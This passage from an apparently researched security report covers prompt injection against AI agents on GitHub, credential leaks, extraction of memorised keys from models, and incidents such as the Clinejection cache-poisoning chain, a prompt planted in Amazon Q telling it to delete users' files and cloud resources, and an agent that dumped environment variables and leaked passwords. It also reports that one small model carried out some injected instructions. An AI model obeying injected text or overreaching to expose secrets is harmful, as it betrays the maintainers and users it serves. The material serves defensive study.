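Many of the attackers chose their targets with care. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search-software company Elastic. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's workflow files.

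However, one account posted 11 of the 43 on a single day, all in its own repositories. It used these posts to tell any agent that took on the work to star its projects and follow it. Some of the other attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because a thief could use the same services, but they excluded 11 other posts that were clearly harmless tests.

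Repository owners rarely attack the people who visit their projects. The researchers found four attacks in the README files (the introductory pages) of the two million most-starred repositories, consisting of two texts that each appeared twice. One text contained an instruction for any language model that read it to buy a cryptocurrency token. The researchers found no attacks in another 250,000 README files from newly created repositories.

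### Markers that anyone can copy

Projects increasingly use hidden comments to pass messages between their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. The agent with the earliest claim takes the task. Between June and September 2026, the rate of such messages in new issues and pull requests rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million. This accounts for most of the growth in hidden text. Attacks did not increase over the same period. There were 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, and 11 of the June attacks were posts from one account.

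These markers are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can post an identical one. If an agent or script acts on a marker without checking who wrote it, a stranger can give it instructions. A false claim on a task might only stop the project's agents from taking it, but a false approval could be much worse. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check.

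The researchers didn't examine whether the receiving programs check who wrote a post, so we don't know how many of these projects are vulnerable. They found no attack that copied a project's real marker. GitHub records who wrote each post, so a fairly simple fix is for programs to ignore markers from anyone outside the project.

### Replaying the attacks

Finding an attack on GitHub doesn't show that it worked, so Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 attacks to five models to estimate whether it could work. Each model acted as the targeted agent, with short instructions and imitation tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out.

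OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). The other four models, three from Anthropic and a larger one from OpenAI, carried out none. Four of the eight attempts to forge a decision succeeded, as did four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort issues. This is a concern for maintainers because a small, cheap model is a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

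Each model had only one attempt at each attack, and the real projects' instructions and protections may differ from the imitation ones. With no successes in 43 attempts, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 8% by the Wilson formula. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the stronger models, returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, so those attacks failed but the issues also went unsorted.

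When the researchers removed the HTML comments before the models read the posts, no attack succeeded. They had collected only attacks hidden in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The result confirms that the hidden text caused the eight successes, but it doesn't show that the filter would stop attacks written in visible text.

GitHub already removes these comments before its Copilot cloud agent reads a post, which blocks Guan's method. The same filter would disable the markers that projects use to coordinate their agents, along with hidden notes that set a reviewer's language. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots write.

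### Why exposure is common and attempts look rare

The 3.7% and one-in-3.3-million figures are shares of different things. Nakibly and Babo divided the attacks by all posts on GitHub, many of which are in projects with no agent to attack. The number of attempts on a particular project matters more to its owner. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four hidden attacks between March and August 2026, and Microsoft's Agent Framework received three in July alone. OpenAI's Codex received two in April, including one disguised as an update to the labelling agent's instructions. Owners of well-known projects with a public AI issue sorter should expect attempts.

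Most of the exposed projects have probably not been attacked in this way. Wang and colleagues found 496 exploitable workflows in 440 repositories, while the 43 attacks reached only 32 repositories. Even if all 32 were among the 440, the other 408 would have no recorded attack of this kind.

The count of AI attacks is low but could rise quickly if someone targeted agents across many projects. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a campaign in which someone hid shell commands in at least 83 posts to 61 repositories, mostly within 43 minutes on 1 September. The commands targeted ordinary scripts that paste a post's text into a shell, with no AI involved, so Nakibly and Babo excluded this kind of attack from the AI census. Radware, the security company where both work, found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. The campaign shows that one person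 can post more attacks in an hour than the AI census found in about a year of data.

The census also missed known attacks. Datadog reports that an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw opened malicious issues and pull requests in two of the company's public repositories in February and March 2026. The attacker targeted GitHub workflows, including those that use language models. The 43 attacks in the census include none in a Datadog repository, and they do not include the February attack on Cline. The census used the incomplete archive for those months and counted only hidden instructions, so it would have excluded an attack in an issue's visible title.

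An attacker may not need to hide the instructions. Microsoft describes an attempt to plant malware by asking an AI issue handler for a "diagnostic telemetry" feature. It believes the attacker was testing the text on a copy of a well-known project before using it elsewhere. A maintainer might mistake such a request for an ordinary suggestion, and a search for hidden text would miss it if it were written openly.

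The complete part of the collection, from June to September, covers new issues and pull requests but not comments, commit messages, code or files such as AGENTS.md. The researchers had no access to private repositories, and they would have missed any attack deleted before they collected the data. Deletion seems uncommon among the attacks they did find, however. When they checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged. Eight had been deleted, seven of them by the owner of the single account that had posted 11 of the attacks. Only one attacked project had deleted the attack on it. Several projects had closed the issue, but an agent that searches old issues can still read the text of a closed one.

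## Counts of leaked credentials in code, training data and model output

The census of hidden instructions found only 43 attacks on other people's agents, but developers accidentally publish millions of passwords and keys. A key in public code can keep working for years, and web crawlers may copy it into training data, where a model could memorise it. There is extensive evidence of leaks in public code, but much less evidence that commercial models output keys that still work.

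### Secrets in public commits

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025. That was 34% more than in 2024, the largest yearly rise since the company began counting in 2021.

However, the number of public commits grew even faster, by 43% to 1.94 billion. The rate was about 15 leaked secrets per 1,000 commits, roughly 6% lower than the year before. The total number of leaks therefore rose because people published more code. AI tools may have contributed by making code quicker to write, which would increase the number of leaks even if AI-written code contained secrets no more often than human-written code.

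The scanner looks for strings in a known format, such as a provider's usual prefix, and uses machine learning to classify passwords and other secrets that have no known format. GitGuardian filters out strings that are harmless examples and, based on internal tests, puts the filter's precision at about 99%.

Keys for AI services made up 1,275,105 of the secrets, an increase of 81%. GitGuardian added many detectors for such services during the year, which could explain part of the rise, although it says it revises earlier figures when better detection changes them materially. Keys for new services also tend to leak more at first because GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads when it detects a secret, doesn't yet cover their formats. For example, GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

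Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reports more than 500,000 working credentials in public repositories. About 200,000 of them appeared after GitHub turned on push protection by default.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Developers are less careful when they expect only colleagues to read a file, but a coding agent working in the repository can read it too.

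### What the Claude Code figure measures

The report's best-known figure is that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Others have drawn more from it than the data supports. The headline of SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* applies it to AI assistants in general, and the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presents the tools as the cause of the doubling. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", because a developer decides what to commit.

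Claude Code's leak rate also changed considerably during 2025. It peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. Over the same year, the number of public commits it co-authored grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million a month by December. The yearly figure of about double the human rate therefore describes the tool poorly even at the end of 2025, and describes its current versions less well still.

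GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The rate was already declining after August, though a better model may have helped. The tool was also gaining users quickly, and new users may have worked differently from early adopters.

The yearly and monthly figures are also inconsistent. Claude Code's commits made up 0.4% of the total, or about 7.8 million, and more than a quarter of them came in December, when the rate was 13 per 1,000. Even if every other month had matched the August peak, the yearly average would have been about 26 per 1,000, or 2.6%, which is below the reported yearly rate. Counting commits with a secret instead of individual secrets can't account for the difference, because each such commit contains at least one secret. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the exact size of the yearly gap is uncertain.

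Part of the gap probably comes from commit size. From April onwards, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as human ones. If every line were equally likely to contain a secret, a commit twice as long would leak twice as often, so commit size would explain most of the August difference. GitGuardian reports in one passage that the sizes had evened out by the end of the year, but in another that Claude Code's commits remained larger. If they did remain larger, then by December Claude Code was leaking fewer secrets per line than people were.

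The people who use the tool also differ from other developers. Someone starting an app with an AI assistant may be new to programming and need to connect several outside services, each with its own key. That person might leak more than an experienced programmer maintaining an old library, whichever tools they used. GitGuardian's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the user or the project.

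The comparison also depends on labels that are easily lost. GitGuardian identifies these commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. If a developer removes the line, the commit counts as human. *Agent or Human?* (2026) therefore recommends treating such labels as a lower bound on the number of agent commits, and "human" as meaning only that no sign of an agent was found. Missing labels could hide a real difference by putting some AI-written code in the human group. They could also make the labelled commits look worse, if careful developers are more likely to remove the line.

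A fairer test would compare agent and human commits of similar size from the same repositories and period, as *Agent or Human?* does when it tests ways of detecting agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests instead and found the opposite of GitGuardian's result. Hard-coded credentials (secrets written directly into the code) appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. The difference remained statistically significant after correction.

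Both results could be right, because another person often reviews a pull request, while GitGuardian's commits include experiments that nobody else was meant to read. *Not All Agents Are Equal* also averages results across five agents, which may hide differences between them. The two results don't support a general claim that AI tools make developers leak more or fewer secrets.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the subject and recommends its own scanner in the report, so readers have reason to look closely at how it presents the numbers. But the report also includes the monthly figures that weaken its most quoted claim.

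### Leaks through the agent's own files

Some leaks are more clearly connected to AI because the file that holds the secret exists only to serve an agent. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP configuration files. Agents often need a key to use an MCP tool, and popular set-up guides show users how to write the key into the configuration file. If a user commits that file to a public repository, the key becomes public.

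The company confirmed that 2,117 of these secrets, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. Some of the others may also have worked, because a scanner can't test every kind of key. For example, it may be unable to identify or reach the system that a private database password opens.

Saved permissions can also leak credentials. Claude Code asks before it runs certain commands, and the developer can choose not to be asked again. If the approved command contains a password, the saved approval can contain it too. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets exposed this way in 1,994 repositories. This is better evidence than the commit comparison of a fault in how the tool works, because the tool created the record that leaked. However, the total is tiny compared with 28.65 million.

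Credential counts also miss other private material. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Agents had used public hosting as a workaround for sharing screenshots. A screenshot of a customer's account may contain no key, so a scanner that searches text for keys would miss it.

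### Credentials exposed by agent skills

Skills installed to extend an agent can leak the installer's secrets as well as the skill author's. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 17,022 skills, a random tenth of the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace.

The researchers first searched the skills' text and code for signs of unsafe credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container containing fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on its ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the material it read. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and judged that 907 were using credentials legitimately.

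That left 520 leaking skills, or 3.1% of the sample. The reviewers judged 437 of them careless and 83 malicious. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an attacker.

Among the careless skills, the category that includes debug messages accounted for 1,007 of 1,371 problems (73.5%). Programmers often print a value to check that a script is working. In an ordinary program, that may expose a token only to the person running it. But an agent reads what its scripts print, so the token enters the model's context and can leak from there like any other secret in a prompt. With brokered credentials, a separate program holds the key and makes the request for the agent, so the script never has the key and can't print it.

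Chen and colleagues describe 89.6% of the 520 skills as exploitable during normal execution, but their test results suggest that this is too broad. In 283 skills, the credential leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. In the other 237, it leaked in at most one ordinary run but in at least one run with an injected instruction. The credentials were fake, so the runs show that a skill would expose whatever key its user supplied, but not that anyone had stolen a real one.

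The researchers found another 107 skills, about 0.6% of the sample, whose developers had left real credentials in the published files. In 72% of these cases, the project's commit messages mentioned an AI tool such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that coding assistants spread insecure habits, but they give no comparable figure for skills without hard-coded credentials. The share might be just as high among those skills, since people who write add-ons for AI agents probably use AI heavily.

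After the researchers reported the problems, the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hard-coded credentials. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which don't update when the original changes. The reliable remedy is for the owner to revoke the credentials, which makes the copies useless.

### Secrets on pipeline machines

Data stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack provides rare evidence of the secrets that pipeline machines hold. In late November 2025, attackers placed malicious code in npm packages. When someone installed a package, the code searched the machine for secrets and uploaded them to GitHub repositories. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 affected machines and found that 59% were pipeline runners rather than personal computers.

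The machines held 33,185 different secrets, and at least 3,760 still worked when the company tested them. More than a thousand of the working secrets were GitHub access tokens, which can let a thief read private code or change a project. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than a hundred. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing it from a settings file would often have left copies elsewhere.

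These machines aren't a random sample, since each had installed a malicious package. Runners are also temporary, so a project that installed the package on every run could have exposed a new runner each time. The 59% may therefore overstate the share of affected teams whose pipelines were compromised.

The attackers didn't need a language model to steal the secrets, but the data is relevant to AI because a coding agent on one of these machines might have been able to read the same files. Isbarov and colleagues planted the secrets in the GitInject tests, whereas these figures show that real runners often hold secrets worth stealing.

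### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian retests old leaked secrets to see whether anyone has revoked them. Of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, so owners revoked only about 9% of the remaining secrets that year. At that pace, a secret that has lasted three years is likely to last several more.

Many teams leave a key active because revoking it can break the systems that depend on it. A team may have copied the same key into its build scripts, several repositories and the settings of an outside service, and revoking it breaks all of them until someone installs a replacement.

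The 64% covers only keys that worked in 2022, so it doesn't mean that most leaked secrets remain usable. Many never worked, or their owners revoked them before the first test. But a key that stays valid for years may still work after it has been copied into a web archive and then a training set, so a model that memorises it could output a live credential.

### Secrets in training data

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes how Truffle Security used its scanner, TruffleHog, to search Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI developers use. The December 2024 version of the archive held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. Where possible, TruffleHog tested each key with the service that had issued it, and it counted only those that worked.

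It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one in every thousand pages searched. There were far more pages than secrets because almost two thirds of the secrets were on more than one page. One key for the property-rating service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. Some software firms had used a single key on many clients' websites.

A model is more likely to memorise a key that appears repeatedly in its training data. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models were disproportionately likely to regenerate repeated sequences. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates and scanning for secrets before training.

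The title of Leon's article overstates the evidence. Truffle Security scanned the raw archive, not the data that DeepSeek or any other company used. Developers usually filter out much of the archive, which may remove some secrets. The scan shows that working keys were available in a common source of training data, but not that a particular model learned any of them.

Leon is more concerned that web pages with keys written into their code could teach a model to suggest the same practice to developers. Expired keys and made-up examples would have the same effect, so a filter that removed only working keys would leave much of the problem in place. If developers follow the suggestion and publish their code, their keys may end up in a later archive. Leon acknowledges that the scan didn't test this and that other parts of training also affect what a model suggests.

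### Recovering keys from a model

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024), Huang and colleagues removed credentials from public GitHub files and asked commercial code-completion tools to fill the gaps. Some suggestions matched the originals. The tools also produced other secret strings, and the researchers identified two credentials that were still valid.

That method helps the tool a lot, because the attacker already has the surrounding code. It also tests older completion tools, so its results are weak evidence about current agents.

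In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker doesn't have the original file and sees only the text a model returns, as a paying customer would. The attacker starts with the standard public code for calling a service and makes small changes, such as renaming variables, in case one version resembles the code in the training data. The attacker then discards answers in the wrong format and trains a second model on the rest. This local model can combine fragments from different answers and generate more guesses without further requests to the original model. A final filter removes guesses with suspicious repetition, since real keys look random.

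To measure how well this worked, the researchers fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on code containing 100 keys from each of five providers. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three models. "Direct request" means taking the model's most likely answer. The last column gives the share of plausible guesses that were real keys.

| Provider | Keys recovered by direct request, of 100 | Keys recovered by the new method, of 100 | Real keys among guesses |
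|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 37–50 | 45–57 | 23.4% |
| Google | 51–59 | 56–65 | 24.3% |
| OpenAI | 4–14 | 6–17 | 2.4% |
| OpenRouter | 28–44 | 39–51 | 8.3% |
| Stripe | 3–56 | 5–60 | 4.8% |

The last column averages the three models' results for only the prompts that altered the code least. Prompts with heavier changes mostly did worse, especially for DeepSeek and Google keys.

Direct requests recovered nearly as many keys as more sophisticated attacks. An attacker would have more trouble telling real keys from invented ones. Only about one in 42 plausible guesses at OpenAI keys was real. An attacker could test them all against the provider's service, but the provider might notice so many failed attempts.

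These rates don't apply to commercial models. The researchers deliberately trained small models on a few hundred short pieces of code, each containing a key. Commercial models are trained on far more data, in which a particular key may appear only once.

Zhao and colleagues therefore tried the method on three existing models. They recovered three keys from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. Five were DeepSeek keys and one was a Google key. A GitHub search found public matches for all six. A model is extremely unlikely to generate a long random string by chance that someone has already published, so the matches are good evidence that the models had memorised the keys.

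The researchers didn't try to use the keys, for ethical reasons, so some or all may have been cancelled. They also don't say how many guesses it took to get the six, so the success rate is unknown. Because every key was already on GitHub, an attacker could have found it more easily with a search. Extraction would be more dangerous for a key that came from private code, or one that its owner had deleted from public view but never cancelled. The matches show that all six keys were still public, so the experiment recovered neither kind.

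### Training on Copilot users' data

Private code can reach a training set through the tools developers use to write it. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began using interaction data from users of its individual Copilot plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) to train AI models unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* defines this data as what users type, what Copilot produces, code snippets and the surrounding context. Copilot Business and Enterprise are excluded.

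GitHub says it doesn't train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning the code stored on its servers. But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, the tool reads parts of the code to make suggestions, and those parts count as interaction data. Suppose a volunteer on the date library also has a private project and a personal Pro plan. If the volunteer asks Copilot to fix a settings file that contains a password, the request may include the password, and GitHub could then collect it for training.

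GitHub uses filters to detect and remove sensitive information from the data it collects, and it doesn't give that data to outside model providers for their own training. It may share the data with affiliates such as Microsoft, but a user's opt-out applies to them too. People who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement keep that setting. Opting out later stops further collection, but GitHub doesn't promise to remove what a model has already learned.

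Some developers put real secrets in their requests to language models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of coding conversations with these models for strings that resembled keys. After automatic filtering, the researchers read 209 of the conversations and found that users had supplied real secrets in 84 of them. Those 84 contained only 34 different keys, because some users had sent the same request repeatedly. Some of the keys still worked. The conversations weren't from Copilot, so they don't show how often Copilot users send secrets. An assistant that reads files automatically could also pick up a key that the user never meant to send.

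None of this shows that GitHub's change has leaked anyone's password. For that to happen, a secret would have to enter a Copilot session, get past GitHub's filters and appear in the training data in a form that the model memorised. Someone would then have to extract it and recognise it as real. Developers' prompts make the first step plausible and the extraction experiments make the last one plausible, but GitHub does not say how many secrets its filters miss. Even a perfect filter for secrets would not stop users from poisoning a model through their feedback, which Hillel and colleagues showed is possible in simulation.

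Outsiders could test the whole route by putting unique fake keys into Copilot sessions and later trying to extract them from models trained on the data. Recovering a key would prove that private material can pass from one user to another. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the filter might have removed the key, the model might not have memorised it, or the researchers might have used the wrong prompt.

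## Reported incidents

Nakibly and Babo's census found attempts in GitHub posts to steer other people's agents, but an attempt isn't evidence that anyone lost anything. Victims and security companies have also published reports of attacks that succeeded. Journalists and vendors tend to call all of these AI security incidents, although the role of AI varied widely. In some cases, an agent may have let the attacker in, or the attacker turned an AI tool against its own users. In others, thieves used ordinary methods to attack software that serves AI. Removing the AI agent from the pipeline would therefore have prevented some of these attacks but not others.

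### From an issue title to an unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. Aikido had warned about this combination in PromptPwnd.

The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how a stranger could get from there to Cline's releases:

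1. The attacker opens an issue, and the workflow copies its title into Claude's prompt. Khan's test title resembled an error message and told the agent to install a helper tool before it continued.
2. The agent installs the package, which starts a script inside it. The package's address seems to belong to Cline's own repository, although the code comes from the attacker's fork. Claude never sees the script and so has no chance to refuse it.
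3. The script fills the repository's cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then deletes the least recently used entries, including the genuine ones.
4. The script saves altered files under the names that the nightly release workflow will look for. GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, so the attacker has to force out the originals first.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow loads the altered files. They run on a machine that holds the publishing tokens for npm and two marketplaces for editor extensions.

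Khan tested the start of this chain in a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. A recent change by GitHub had made the cache steps much easier. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared an overfull cache only once a day. It now does so immediately, so an attacker can complete these steps in a single run.

The issue-sorting workflow shared a cache with the release process, which a maintainer checking the workflow's permissions could easily have missed. Those permissions looked fairly safe, since the repository token could only read code and edit issues, and the only other secret within direct reach was an Anthropic key. Separate credentials for nightly and full releases wouldn't have helped much. The marketplaces tie a token to the publisher and npm ties it to the package, so a token for nightly versions could also publish the version that most people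 install.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline, without getting a proper answer. He published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the developers removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace their credentials, but they deleted the wrong npm token. They then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

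On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations. Cline compared its other releases with their source code and found no discrepancies. The damage was slight only because the attacker chose a harmless addition, and the same token could have been used to publish a credential stealer.

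The attacker probably got the token through the AI agent, but this is not proven. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed several times in a way that matched a trace left by Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate cache poisoning. This is good evidence that someone had poisoned the cache. Khan calls the issue sorter the most obvious way in but adds that the attacker's first step is unclear. Neither he nor Cline identifies an issue that carried the injection.

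Cline has since removed the AI workflows and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with temporary credentials tied to a particular workflow run. When its developers revoke a credential, they now test that it has stopped working instead of trusting a dashboard.

### AI tools turned against their users

In July 2025 an attacker altered the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, by adding a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. In its security bulletin, Amazon traced the change to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the project's build settings. The altered version reached users, but Amazon found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running, and Amazon issued a replacement.

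The following month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of build tools for JavaScript. Its maintainers traced the theft of their publishing token to a workflow that ran part of a pull request's title as a command, with no AI involved. Once installed, the malware looked for AI command-line tools on the victim's computer and prompted them to search for secrets. Ganesan (2026) reports in *Agent Authenticator* that the malware stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines.

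An AI tool is convenient for finding credentials because it can recognise a likely secret in a file that the malware's author never thought of, and the developer has often already given it permission to read the disk. However, the malware could have read the same files itself. Ganesan's total doesn't separate the credentials the AI tools found from those the rest of the malware collected, so it can't be used to work out how many would have been safe on a machine with no AI tool installed.

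On 5 June 2026, according to Kurmi (2026) of StepSecurity, an attacker used a compromised contributor account to push a malicious change to durabletask, a Microsoft project on GitHub. The change included configuration files that started a credential stealer when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or Visual Studio Code. GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four Microsoft organisations. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft was investigating and that the exact extent of the breach was unclear.

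This attack resembles those in the GitInject tests, but the attacker didn't have to manipulate a model, because the files launched a program directly, as the `.mcp.json` file could in Anthropic's action. The figure of 73 is a poor measure of the harm because it counts projects that GitHub took offline, not developers who lost credentials.

### LiteLLM's unrevoked key

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use many companies' AI models through one interface. Machines that run it may hold keys for several AI services, which makes them attractive targets. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline published a version that stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

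In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM engineer Mateo Wang (2026) traces the attack to a mistake made nearly five months earlier. On 27 May, a developer committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. The company quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

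The agents on the platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. The company had given them one belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation instead of creating a limited account for them. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, which gave full control of every LiteLLM repository. The token also bypassed the extra identity check that GitHub requires for sensitive changes, because GitHub treats such a token as having already passed the check.

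The attacker then created temporary branches in LiteLLM's internal repositories and ran workflows there to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the records of these runs disappeared within minutes.

The attacker had three people's tokens and tried to propose a change under one name and approve it under another. This failed at first because the repository that controls releases had strict rules about who could approve changes. The attacker then switched to the owner's token and disabled the rules. After that, the release process took its code from "Berri-AI", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI" account.

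As a final safeguard, LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in its office. The company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to release fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Wang concedes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably made the attack less noticeable but wasn't what made it possible.

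The malicious package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. Copies on another distribution service stayed up for almost an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to that service.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the cloud-security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

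LiteLLM temporarily removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. It also changed how it produces the signatures that let users check where a package came from. It replaced its signing key on 23 October and had stopped using a stored key by mid-November (LiteLLM, 2026). This prevents a thief from copying the key, but it would probably not have exposed this attack, because the company's own pipeline built the malicious version and gave it a genuine signature.

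In *The plumbing is now the target*, published on 31 October, Neely (2026) argues that this "AI security incident" involved no model. Nobody had to trick a model, and the agents did nothing wrong, but the AI project made an ordinary leak much more harmful. The company had left the owner's token on the platform so that its agents could open pull requests. A human developer would have used a personal account, whereas the agents shared one very powerful credential behind a single key.

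### Two other compromised AI packages

LiteLLM had already been attacked in March. On the 24th, LiteLLM (2026) announced that someone might have used a maintainer's PyPI account to publish malicious packages, and that it suspected a link to the compromise of the security scanner Trivy. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) describes Trivy as the route into the project. The packages were available for about 40 minutes, and G DATA, a security vendor, writes that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded them. Investigators later connected the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police charged two alleged members.

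On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building AI agents, on PyPI. The first appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30. Wiz's Benjamin Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, explains that the malware ran every time Python started on an affected machine, even for programs unrelated to agents. It searched mainly for Microsoft cloud credentials, but also for GitHub, npm and AI service tokens.

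The second version also requested from GitHub the temporary tokens that a workflow uses to prove its identity to Microsoft's cloud. In some set-ups, a thief can exchange such a token for cloud access, and so could have entered a team's cloud account even if the runner held no long-lived cloud password.

The harm was limited because the malware sent everything to a free public service that stops recording after 100 requests. Read confirmed that the service had captured at most 50. Several of those could have come from one machine, because the malware ran every time Python started. For comparison, the package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 220 in 55 minutes at a steady rate.

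Nobody outside Microsoft knows how the attacker got in. The malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub and lacked a file that genuine releases include, which suggests the attacker uploaded them directly to PyPI. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted on 22 November that Microsoft had still not explained the cause. The same project received three hidden prompt injections in July, but there is no evidence that they were related to the November attack.

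### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can expose secrets while it tries to do what its user asked. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, TechRadar, 22 November 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

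The mechanism is plausible because an agent that lacks a setting will often look for it elsewhere, and listing every variable is a quick way to find it. Any passwords in that list then usually reach the model's provider in the prompt, so the owner should replace them even if no other outsider saw them.

NordLayer, the security vendor that reported the case, has a commercial reason to publicise it. The "confession" adds little evidence, because a model can produce a fluent admission of something it didn't do, particularly when a user asks whether it leaked anything. A log of the commands the model ran would be much better evidence.

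LiteLLM itself reported a better-documented leak, caused by an ordinary bug. In some set-ups, a safety filter returned a user's entire request, and LiteLLM wrote it to its logs along with the API key. LiteLLM dates the report to 18 March 2026 but says it is unknown how long the leak lasted. Administrators could see the keys in spending records, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see them there. LiteLLM fixed the bug and reports no misuse.

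### Ordinary credential theft

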